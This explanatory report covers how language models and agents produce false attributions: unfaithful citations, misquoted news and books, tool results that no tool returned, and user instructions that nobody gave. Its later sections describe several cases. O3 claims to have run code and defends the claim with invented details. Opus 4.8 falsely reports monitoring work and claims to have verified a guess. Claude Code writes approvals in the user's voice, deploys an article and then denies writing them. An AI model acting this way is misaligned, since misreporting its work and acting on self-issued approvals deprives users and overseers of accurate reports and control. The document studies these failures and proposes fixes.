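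Less direct evidence suggests that the newest systems seldom invent a whole work. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 do so and failed every time, though its references consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid identifiers. Губайловский's Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study that tracked the known weaknesses of language models over time and found that the latest models hardly ever cite non-existent works. Neither result separates the effect of search from that of a better model.

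Retrieving documents hasn't stopped legal research tools from hallucinating. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which tools that use retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Those rates cover hallucinations in general, so they can't be compared with a rate for invented court decisions.

The number of invented references in published papers can grow even as models invent them less often. If models invent references half as often, but authors take three times as many references from them without checking, the number of invented references in print rises by half. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were still increasing at the end of their data in 2025, after search tools had become common. They suggest that AI search may have contributed to the steep rise that began in mid-2024, because it encouraged authors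 to let software find their references.

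## How do real documents and real people come to be credited with words they never produced?

Searching a library catalogue can show that a cited work doesn't exist, but not that a citation misrepresents a real one. If a travel assistant cites an airline's refund policy for a rule that isn't in it, the link works and the page is genuine, so the traveller has to read the policy to find the error.

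False attributions can arise when a model cites a document for an answer it already has, or when it rewords a passage but keeps the quotation marks. People also create them by printing a model's summary as if it were someone's own words.

### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful if the model also relied on that document to make the claim.

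In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany. The model has one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model generated the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed, the same citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. A model that works this way might also incorrectly cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

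Only the nightlife citation is a fabricated attribution. The first document names Berlin as the capital, so an unfaithful citation to it misleads the reader only about where the model got its answer. But a model that picks documents by matching words will sometimes pick one that doesn't contain the claim. Some systems produce unfaithful citations by design, because they write the answer before searching for documents to support it.

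Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used 1,444 real user questions and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages.
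2. The researchers added the cited words, here just the actor's name, to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for them.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for the same words.

The altered passage was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and broke off with the actor's name. It did not mention *Rocky*, but the model cited it for the answer.

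With passages chosen at random like this one, the model cited the altered text in 116 of 936 cases, or 12 percent. The rate was 57 percent for passages the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else. These figures exclude the cases, about a third of the total, in which the second answer no longer contained the same words.

The 57 percent is a share of the altered passages, so it doesn't mean that 57 percent of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. It is also harder to interpret than the 12 percent, because a passage about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" might look like real support, while Nixon's speech could not.

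To check that the altered passages didn't support the answers, Wallat and colleagues gave the model each altered passage it had cited, on its own. It produced the original words in only 14 to 21 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 percent when given passages it had originally cited. The difference supports their reading, but the second range is surprisingly low for passages that supposedly were the source of the answer. The experiment also can't show whether the model was answering from memory. A few matching words were sometimes enough for the model to cite a passage, at least in this one model, which is now old.

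Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model which answers from memory should either cite nothing or name its own memory as the source.

### Right answers with the wrong evidence

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models can point to the exact place in a document that supports an answer. The researchers gave 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs averaging about 41 pages each. For each part of its answer, a model had to name the document and page and give the coordinates of a box around the evidence.

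To identify the crucial evidence, Ma and colleagues used software that hid one piece at a time from a strong model. A piece counted as crucial if the model could no longer answer correctly without it. Another model then graded each answer from 0 to 5 and, on the same scale, how well the cited evidence supported it. A response passed the strict test if its answer scored at least 4 and either the evidence also scored at least 4 or the cited boxes matched at least 60 percent of the crucial pieces. A box matched if the area it shared with the correct box was at least half of the area the two covered together.

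| Model | Average answer score, out of 100 | Responses that passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open model on the strict test | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The quality of a model's answers is evidently a poor guide to the quality of its citations. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus answered about equally well, but GPT-5.4 passed the strict test more than three times as often. The first column averages grades and the second counts passes, so the gap between them is not the share of correct answers with wrong evidence.

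Ma and colleagues sorted the failures to check whether the weaker models had found the right evidence but drawn their boxes badly. Only 1 to 5 percent of the failures were imprecise boxes around the right evidence, while 35 to 52 percent were boxes on the wrong page or the wrong part of a page. The rest were wrong answers.

This doesn't fully settle the matter, because a model that handles coordinates badly could miss the right paragraph entirely. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly but drew boxes that enclosed blank areas or cut off the evidence. This looks more like a failure to give the location than a poor choice of evidence, since a model has no obvious reason to choose a blank area. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) addresses the problem by having models identify evidence through language instead of coordinates.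 It also defines a more direct measure, the fraction of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate evidence.

When a citation points to the wrong paragraph of the right document, "the contract allows this" may be true while "clause 4 allows this" is false. A lawyer who checks clause 4 may reject a correct answer. With several documents, the wrong evidence may also come from a different author. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 69 percent of the crucial evidence when it had one document, but 55 percent when the evidence was spread over several.

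### How assistants quote the news

News is a harder test of attribution because articles contain many speakers, and reporters mix quotation with paraphrase. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025.

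They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31 percent. The companies have since replaced the models behind these products, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the figures in July 2026. By then, 10 percent of people in a Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news.

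The 31 percent includes answers that gave no source at all, so it is not a rate of fabricated attribution. Gemini also raised the average a great deal, with significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, against 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. This was partly because Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything from that broadcaster. Journalists found incorrect or unverifiable sourcing claims of this kind in 54 percent of its answers and in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited several statements to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. CBC's journalists found such statements only in interviews with experts.

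The broadcasters' wording may have contributed to this. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and EBU suspects that Gemini complied by naming the broadcaster instead of finding its articles. People who ask about the news without such a request might see fewer false attributions.

Direct quotations are closer to the subject here. Of the 1,053 answers that contained any, 12 percent had significant problems with their accuracy. The rate was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which quoted least often. EBU counted answers, so the share of individual quotations that were false is unknown. Its examples include all three forms of fabricated attribution:

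| What the assistant reported | What the source contains | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini quoted a description of Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" | No such phrase | Invented |
| ChatGPT had Volodymyr Zelensky call a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | The same words, from Ukraine's economy minister | Transferred |
| Perplexity had a union leader say that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" | She said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" | Distorted |

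The union leader's sentence might pass as a paraphrase, but Perplexity put it in quotation marks under the heading "Key Quotes".

An assistant might also arrive at a false attribution by quoting a reporter's paraphrase as the speaker's own words, or by treating a source's silence as a statement. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said of American tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, and ChatGPT then quoted him as saying "stupid trade war". Radio-Canada's journalist thought ChatGPT had probably taken the phrase from those reports. In the second case, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not, although the broadcaster had taken no position.

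In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent about six months later. The samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the first round used paid versions of some products.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the reverse task in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review. It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. The tools answered incorrectly more than 60 percent of the time and rarely admitted uncertainty, according to Fortune (2025). The excerpts were real, so a tool that named the wrong article credited real words to the wrong source.

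### Peter Vandermeersch's posts

A chatbot's false quotation can reach many more people if the user publishes it. Published examples, like the court cases in Charlotin's database, can show where a check could have stopped such an error, but not how often models make them.

In early 2026, the Dutch freelance journalist Menno van den Bos became suspicious of an article about Journalism 2050, an issue of *Columbia Journalism Review*. The article quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists, but van den Bos couldn't find the quotations in the issue or anywhere else. Its writer was Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and a fellow at the publisher Mediahuis. Van den Bos examined Vandermeersch's newsletter and found fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026).

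Vandermeersch explained that he had used AI tools to summarise reports and had trusted the summaries. He said he had "wrongly put words into people's mouths" when he should have paraphrased, and that some of the quotations reflected his own interpretation.

This explanation leaves two possibilities for each quotation. The summary may have contained an invented quotation, which Vandermeersch copied without opening the report, or it may have contained a paraphrase that he put in quotation marks himself. The first would be the model's error and his failure to check it, while the second would be his own error even if the summary was accurate. The original summaries would show which happened.

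One of the people Vandermeersch misquoted wrote the article in *Columbia Journalism Review*, and she rejects the idea that he should have paraphrased her. She searched for anything she might have said about "immersive knowledge", the subject of her supposed quotation, and found nothing to paraphrase. Vandermeersch apologised, and the affair led to his suspension.

*The New York Times* made a similar mistake when it published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a quotation from him (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). If the summary was accurate and the model presented it as a summary, the model made no false attribution, and the error began when someone treated the summary's wording as Poilievre's.

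### *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth, came out in May 2026. Five days later Ben Mullin, a reporter at *The New York Times*, phoned Rosenbaum to ask for the source of a quotation attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Two days after the call, the newspaper reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI.

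Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, says 26 quotations in his book failed scrutiny. He says he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing.

That would be a different process from the one Vandermeersch described. A writer can copy a quotation correctly from its source, ask a model to improve the surrounding prose, and get back a smoother quotation that nobody said. But rewriting may not explain every case. Rosenbaum says the journalist Kara Swisher never said the words the book credited to her. A model may have changed her words beyond recognition or invented them.

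The manuscript went through five rounds of editing, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum recalls that obvious faults, such as dead links and quotations without a source, were easy to catch, but that some errors that read smoothly survived. Only comparing every quotation with its source would reliably find those. The comparison also has to come after the last use of a model on the text, because a model can alter a quotation that an editor has already approved.

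Rosenbaum accepts responsibility for the errors and has prepared a new edition. He says it quotes Swisher correctly and that he confirmed the wording with her. But his account of the affair contains another doubtful attribution. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed its reply as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". ChatGPT produced the reply, but that doesn't make it a statement of OpenAI's position.

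### *Leiske v. Kidd*

In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a legal-fee dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, told the court that their opponents' brief contained fabricated quotations. The brief cited real decisions, so looking up the case names would have revealed nothing wrong. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes how the quotations got into the brief and what happened next.

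The lawyer who signed the brief had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense its arguments. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without reading the decisions or rechecking the citations. At first he blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check, but later he accepted full responsibility.

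The day after the complaint, he admitted that he had used AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected brief. The new brief removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the decisions, so it still credited the judges with law they had not stated. The defendants had to write to the court again to point this out.

The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. She spared his firm because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and it had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. The plaintiffs still won the fee dispute.

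Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated rulings. When the court demanded an explanation, the prosecutor said he had filed a draft by mistake and didn't mention that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his professional obligations in that explanation.

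## Why do agents report results that no tool returned?

An agent may write a false report such as "The fare search returned a seat at 462 dollars" in three situations. It may never have run a search, perhaps because it has no tool for one. It may have written its answer before the search finished. Or the search may have failed, returning either an error or something that looks like a result but contains no fare. Some of the causes lie in the harness rather than the model.

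### No tool to run

The problem drew attention in April 2025, when the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some, and in one conversation it said it had used its own laptop. When challenged, it tended to defend the claim by inventing more details. Transluce suggested several causes. One possible cause was the software around the model, which removed o3's earlier reasoning from its input between turns, so it had no record to consult when someone asked what it had done.

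A year later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a test for this, using two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked the model to run code, read a file or query a database, although it had no tool for doing so. The other referred to missing material, such as a file the user mentioned but did not attach, or a conversation that never took place. The honest response is to point out the missing tool or material. A model that instead summarises a contract it was never given is attributing invented content to a document.

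The card shows the results in a chart, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, gives the percentages. When the necessary tool was missing, Mythos Preview made something up in 15.2 percent of replies, compared with 38.2 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 64.9 percent for Opus 4.5 and 74.0 percent for Opus 4.6. When material was missing, its rate was 6.2 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for the best earlier model.

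We can infer little about ordinary use from these rates, because Anthropic selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. This selection makes Opus 4.6 look worse than the other models, and it may do the same to closely related models.

Anthropic also read the replies and found that earlier models had often written out a complete tool call followed by a complete result, as if a database had responded. Mythos Preview consistently wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command that users could run themselves. The older behaviour makes some sense because commands in training data usually come with their output, so a model that has written a command is likely to write output next.

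In May 2026 Anthropic repeated both tests on Claude Opus 4.8. It did better than any earlier model when it lacked a tool, but scored below Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 when material was missing, though the margins of error overlapped. The September card for Mythos 5.1 instead includes input hallucination as one score in a broad audit of about 4,100 sessions. Anthropic says such scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so they don't show how often a user would encounter the problem.

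### An answer written before the result

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, traced most of the fabricated results in one experiment to how the harness parsed the model's text. Gurram tested 13 models with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. The harness used ReAct, a common format in which the model writes its tool calls and answers as plain text.

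Normally, the model writes a line that begins "Action:" and stops. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then takes another action or writes a line that begins "Final Answer:". In Gurram's harness, the process often went wrong like this:

1. The model wrote an action, such as a request for the weather in Mumbai.
2. Nothing made it stop there. Developers can set a stop sequence, a piece of text at which the software halts generation, but this harness had none. The model went on to write a final answer containing the weather it expected.
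3. The harness gave priority to a final answer over an action. It found one and ended the run.
4. The action never ran, and the model's guess became the agent's report.

The tool never ran because the model gave its answer before there was a result. Gurram had full logs for the nine proprietary models out of the 13. In 469 of their runs no tool call took place, and in 462 of those the model had written an action and a final answer together.

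Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the answer asserted a result or a completed action even though no tool had returned anything. The fabrication rate was zero for GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5 percent for Gemini-2.0-Flash, and 42.5 percent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, another open model. All of these models are old. GPT-4o's zero comes from only 50 runs, so its true rate in this harness could be as high as 7 percent.

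The rates are lower bounds because Gurram counted cases with a fixed rule, which missed about a third of those a second language model flagged. By that model's count, Gemini-2.0-Flash fabricated results in 65.5 percent of runs.

The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause. In a smaller trial, four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including web search and a program that runs code. They fabricated in 13.8 percent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

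### How much of this is the model's fault?

Gurram treats the rates as specific to models in this particular harness and warns against reading them as a ranking of honesty, with GPT-4o near the top and Gemini-2.0-Flash near the bottom. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61 percent of runs when it wrote its tool calls in ReAct's plain text, and in 93.5 percent when it used native function calling, an interface that keeps tool calls separate from ordinary text.

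One could argue that the model was guessing, not reporting a false result, and that the harness should have stopped it after the action or discarded the rest of its output. A stop sequence after each action would have prevented harm by keeping the guess from reaching the user. Gurram suggests this fix, along with native function calling and a rule that rejects any final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't run.

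This argument excuses too much. The model labelled its guess "Final Answer" and stated it as a fact. Models also behaved differently in the same position, as the judging model's labels show for runs in which no tool had run:

| Model | Runs with no tool call, out of 200 | Share of those with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 86% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 126 | 77% |
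| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 190 | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 | 24% |

GPT-4o-mini also skipped most of its tool calls, but it usually didn't report a result afterwards. An answer that leaves a placeholder for the temperature, or says only what the agent is going to do, doesn't attribute anything to the tool. The harness made it possible to fabricate a result in every row, but the models differed in how often they did so.

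Whether the model or the harness is at fault, the user receives a fabricated attribution, because the tool log contains no result. Fault still matters when deciding what to fix. A developer who blames the model may replace it and keep the faulty harness. If the developer fixes only the harness, the model may still invent a result when another one is missing.

A harness can also cause an agent to misreport a result even when the agent wrote the correct tool call. In most of the runs discussed here, Gurram's software changed one argument of the first tool call after the model had written it, for example from London to Manchester. An agent that reported the reply as London's weather would be crediting the tool with a result it hadn't returned, and could avoid this only by noticing that the reply didn't match its request. Agents rarely recovered, and when the altered call ran without errors,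 71.0 percent of answers were wrong, compared with 26.3 percent for the same tasks without the change.

Weak scoring can keep developers from noticing invented results. Gurram's benchmark originally came with a short description of each task instead of a correct answer, and a program looked for words from the description in the agent's reply. An invented forecast for Mumbai could pass because it contained the word "Mumbai". The program passed 63.4 percent of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers, but when Gurram checked the same 306 runs against the tool calls and their results, only 5.6 percent were correct.

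### A call that fails

Even if the harness runs every call and waits for the reply, the reply may be useless. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash responds to such replies. They wrote 1,024 test items, each with a question that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The items covered 16 kinds of internal system, from banking to flights, and eight kinds of failure. The test forced the model to call the tool at least once, and repeated calls returned the same unusable reply, so trying again could not help.

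A larger Gemini model sorted the answers. Suppose the tool returned "#Zx!!" in place of a balance. In an honest report, the agent says that the value was unreadable. In a fabrication, it gives a balance anyway, such as $4,182.30. In an unfaithful refusal, it gives no balance but blames a restriction that doesn't exist, such as claiming that it can't access account balances when it has a tool for that. Sethi and colleagues call both fabrications and unfaithful refusals "dishonest", regardless of any intent behind the answer.

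The main prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With that prompt, 97 of 688 answers (14.10 percent) were dishonest, and 96 of those were fabrications. The count excludes the other 336 of the 1,024 items because their questions asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so the model could truthfully have refused on those grounds.

The rate depended heavily on whether the tool's reply said that the call had failed:

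| What the tool returned | Status in the reply | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| A record without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A reply that broke off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
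| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |

When a tool returned an explicit error, the model reported the failure in all 172 cases. This suggests that the timeout in the Lisbon example is one of the safer ways for a fare search to fail. A search that reports success but returns a damaged price would be more likely to lead to an invented fare.

Some of these answers are not fabricated attributions in the sense used here. An agent that gives the balance as "#Zx!!" repeats the tool's output exactly but wrongly presents it as a balance. An agent that reads missing data as zero distorts the output, and one that answers $4,182.30 invents a result. The researchers counted all three as fabrication, so the share of answers with an invented result may be well below 14.10 percent. But they found only one response out of 5,111 that gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

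The prompt made some difference, but the rate was still 10.17 percent without the instruction to rely on the tool's output, so that instruction is not the whole cause. Sethi and colleagues also tested the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, or software kits for building agents. Smolagents' prompt produced dishonest answers 12.06 percent of the time, LlamaIndex's 13.41 percent and CrewAI's 24.67 percent. CrewAI's prompt had the firmest requirement to give a final answer, which may explain its high rate.

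The CrewAI and LlamaIndex figures aren't directly comparable with the 14.10 percent. For those two prompts, the researchers gave the model a recorded exchange with the tool instead of letting it make its own calls, and they counted the items they had left out of the main analysis.

The main results come from one model, and the researchers checked the judging model's labels on only 30 answers. But they repeated part of the experiment with three smaller or open models, and adding the instruction to rely on the tool raised the fabrication rate in all three, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

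### Giving the model a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues then tried three changes to their prompt. When they added an instruction to check the tool's reply, dishonest answers fell from 14.10 to 6.54 percent. When they replaced the instruction to rely on the tool with a checking instruction, the rate fell to 4.51 percent.

The most effective change required the model to begin its answer with a status line, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". It had to choose FAILED whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value. With this change, only 6 of the 688 answers (0.87 percent) were dishonest. Compared with the original prompt, 92 answers improved and one got worse.

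The researchers think the model invents results because the other prompts tell it to answer without saying what to do if it can't. They read the standard prompts of nine frameworks and found none that said what to do when a tool fails. The status line gives the model an accepted alternative to answering. Niimi's prompt for references may have had the same gap.

The position of the line probably matters too, because a model that has just written FAILED is unlikely to follow it with a precise bank balance. In effect, the model writes the error message that the tool left out, and models had already reported honestly when tools returned explicit error messages.

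The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the new instruction named a failure state, put it before the answer and listed examples of failure, all at once. The examples included errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which closely match the failures in the test. The list alone might account for part of the improvement.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the status line makes a model reject good results. Every reply in it was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. To measure this, a developer would need a test in which some of the calls succeed.

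The instruction helped less when the researchers added it to the frameworks' own prompts. On the half of the domains set aside for this test, the rate of dishonest answers fell from 28.29 to 6.09 percent for CrewAI, from 13.41 to 3.56 percent for LlamaIndex, and from 12.06 to 5.81 percent for smolagents. These are useful reductions, but the remaining rates are about four to seven times the 0.87 percent.

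A harness can read the status line as well, and refuse to act on an answer marked FAILED. It could also check each tool's reply and turn a damaged or empty one into an explicit error before the model receives it. Sethi and colleagues propose this check as future work. Their results suggest it would help, and it wouldn't depend on the model following an instruction.

### Long sessions and user reports

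These experiments used short tasks with one clear failure. In longer work, an agent can lose track of whether something is still running. Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked Opus 4.8 to watch several pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and fix any that failed their automatic tests. The agent kept reporting that it was "babysitting" them, but several times the user found a failure that it should have caught.

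The agent's false reports had more than one cause. It had started subagents to do the watching, but each one stopped after one exchange without notice. The agent later explained that it had treated "agent spawned" as "agent watching". Its checks had also been reading the wrong source, so it described failed tests as pending. It fixed both problems, but then let its scheduled checks lapse while the conversation was on another subject, and kept writing that they were running. More than 2,700 turns into the session, the user asked whether it was really watching, and it admitted that it was not.

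The subagents' silent exits resemble the failures that Sethi and colleagues found most dangerous, in which the model gets no sign that something has gone wrong. The lapsed schedule is harder to blame on the harness, because by then the agent had written itself a note about how to monitor properly, and it broke its own rule several times.

In another session, a researcher asked Opus 4.8 to confirm which model had produced a dataset. Opus 4.8 sent a subagent, which couldn't trace the dataset and offered a guess with a caveat. Opus 4.8 checked some side details, then presented the guess as fact and added "I verified this myself". The guess was wrong. Because Opus 4.8 had done some checking, its claim distorted a real check rather than wholly inventing one. Anthropic picked both cases from about 5,600 sessions as examples of the model's shortcomings, so they don't show how often this happens.

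Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported similar trouble at about the same time. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarises complaints they had posted on the product's public issue tracker by early June. The complaints are not measurements, and they come second-hand from someone who sells a handbook on the problem.

According to the reports, the trouble often began when Claude Code ran several tool calls at once. If one call failed, the harness cancelled the others, and their results came back empty or marked as cancelled. Opus 4.8 then sometimes filled in the output it had expected, and in one report it also made up an instruction from the user. Another user complained that the model described results before the tasks had finished.

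If the reports are accurate, a model can score well on Anthropic's missing-tool test and still fabricate tool results. Opus 4.8 had the best score of any Claude model up to then, but that test uses single requests to a model with no tools. In the reported cases, the tools existed and some of the calls had probably worked, so the model had to work out which results were real. The reported fabrication despite cancellation notices also seems to conflict with the finding that explicit errors prevent fabrication, although Sethi and colleagues tested a different model with one call at a time.

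Users also said that the problem disappeared, or became much rarer, when they switched back to Opus 4.7 in the same product. Gurram's comparison, by contrast, used the same model in different interfaces. If the users are right, the cancelled calls left results missing, but Opus 4.8 was more likely than Opus 4.7 to make them up.

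## Why do models report instructions and approvals that nobody gave?

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst typos. Claude Code found five real ones, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft uncorrected. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" and offered to fix the typos.

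On another occasion, Dwyer asked Claude Code for cheap flights. It found some fares and asked whether it should search again for the missing routes. It then wrote a reply that Dwyer never gave, saying "That's enough, thanks!" and that he would look up the remaining routes himself.

In April, Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) added two cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (referring to an expensive Nvidia chip for AI work) and then claimed the user had given the order. In the other, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?", meaning whether to record its changes in the project's history, and then treated its own question as the user's approval.

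When Claude Code writes a message in Dwyer's voice, it invents an instruction that nobody gave. Once that message is in the transcript, saying "that was your message" is a transfer, because it credits Dwyer with words Claude wrote. The commit case is also a distortion, because it turns a question into a yes.

Dwyer had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so nothing stopped it from deploying the article. Some readers told him that the real mistake was giving it so much access. Dwyer replied that users learn which mistakes to expect from an agent and how much freedom to allow it, but that this error is of a different kind. Tighter limits would reduce the damage, but a permission prompt protects a user only if the harness can distinguish the user's answer from other text.

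### Messages that the agent marks as human

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar pattern in agents that were monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model. The agents worked alone in a loop and checked the runs at intervals. Between checks, an agent would sometimes write itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then act on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, which it followed. The post's two examples come from different models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

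A commenter on the post had seen Opus 4.6 do much the same. The agent had asked whether to commit its work and update a file of project instructions. After a notice that a background agent had finished an experiment, the message "Yes, please commit" appeared, followed by a request to update the file with a new default setting. The agent had started to read a file when the user interrupted to say, "I didn't type that". The agent agreed that the message only "appeared as if it came from you" and dropped the task.

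One user got a flat denial and another got an admission, perhaps because Dwyer challenged the agent with a question and the other user challenged it with a statement of fact. Neither reply is good evidence of who wrote the message, or of how the model represented the message's origin when it acted.

In most of these cases, the agent had just asked a question or presented a list that called for a decision, so a message from the user was the natural next thing in the transcript. Gurram traced similar behaviour in tool use, where a model wrote down the result it expected instead of waiting for the tool. One of the bug reports in *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* may also fit, because the model made up a user instruction after cancelled tool calls had left a gap. These are a handful of anecdotes, though, and as Dwyer points out, people may notice the error only when an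 agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

Chat models can write a user's side of a conversation because they learned from all kinds of text before they learned to chat. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how an early model, given "What is 1+1?", might continue with "What is 2+2?". People got answers by writing "User" and "Assistant" in front of the lines, and developers later replaced those words with special markers. Chat training usually doesn't score the model on predicting the user's words, so it gives the model no practice in writing them, but the model still has the ability from its earlier training.

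### A fault in the harness or in the model?

An agent has to get through three steps to act on an instruction it wrote itself:

1. The model writes text that reads like a message from the user.
2. The harness stores the text under some role.
3. The model reads the text back and treats it as the user's.

Dwyer at first thought that Claude Code was labelling the model's internal messages as user messages, which would explain why the model was so confident that he had written them. The rival explanation is that Claude Code correctly labels the messages as the assistant's, but the model misattributes them.

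The raw input that the harness sent to the model gives the role of every message, so it could settle this for any single case. A screenshot of the conversation isn't enough, because it shows only how the product displayed the text.

Some evidence does point to the harness. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code, online by June 2026, list a fix for scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs). Claude Code had treated their deliveries as "keyboard input", as if the user had typed them, which meant they could approve a pending action. But these messages came from programs outside the model, so the bug doesn't explain why the model would write "Please deploy".

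The interface between harness and model may also have made confusion more likely. According to documentation that Anthropic published in 2025, developers could put system instructions at the top of the input but could not add a system message to the conversation. A harness would therefore usually have reported a finished background task in a user message, and the model had to work out from the wording whether a person had typed it. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a newer option that lets developers add system messages during the conversation. The reason it gives is that Claude treats a user message "as coming from the end user".

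Other evidence points to the model. After Dwyer's second article reached the top of the forum Hacker News, several readers questioned his diagnosis because people had reported similar errors with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. Dwyer added their doubts to the article. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a post on the support forum of Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, describes the same behaviour with Opus 4.7. A bug in Claude Code couldn't cause errors in Cursor, but each product could have its own bug, and the post also raises the possibility that the software injects or replays old messages.

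Dwyer also relays an observation that the error tends to occur as a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. That fits a model losing track of a long transcript better than a simple labelling bug. It isn't decisive, because harnesses often summarise the earlier conversation when the window fills up, and a poor summary could mix up the speakers by itself.

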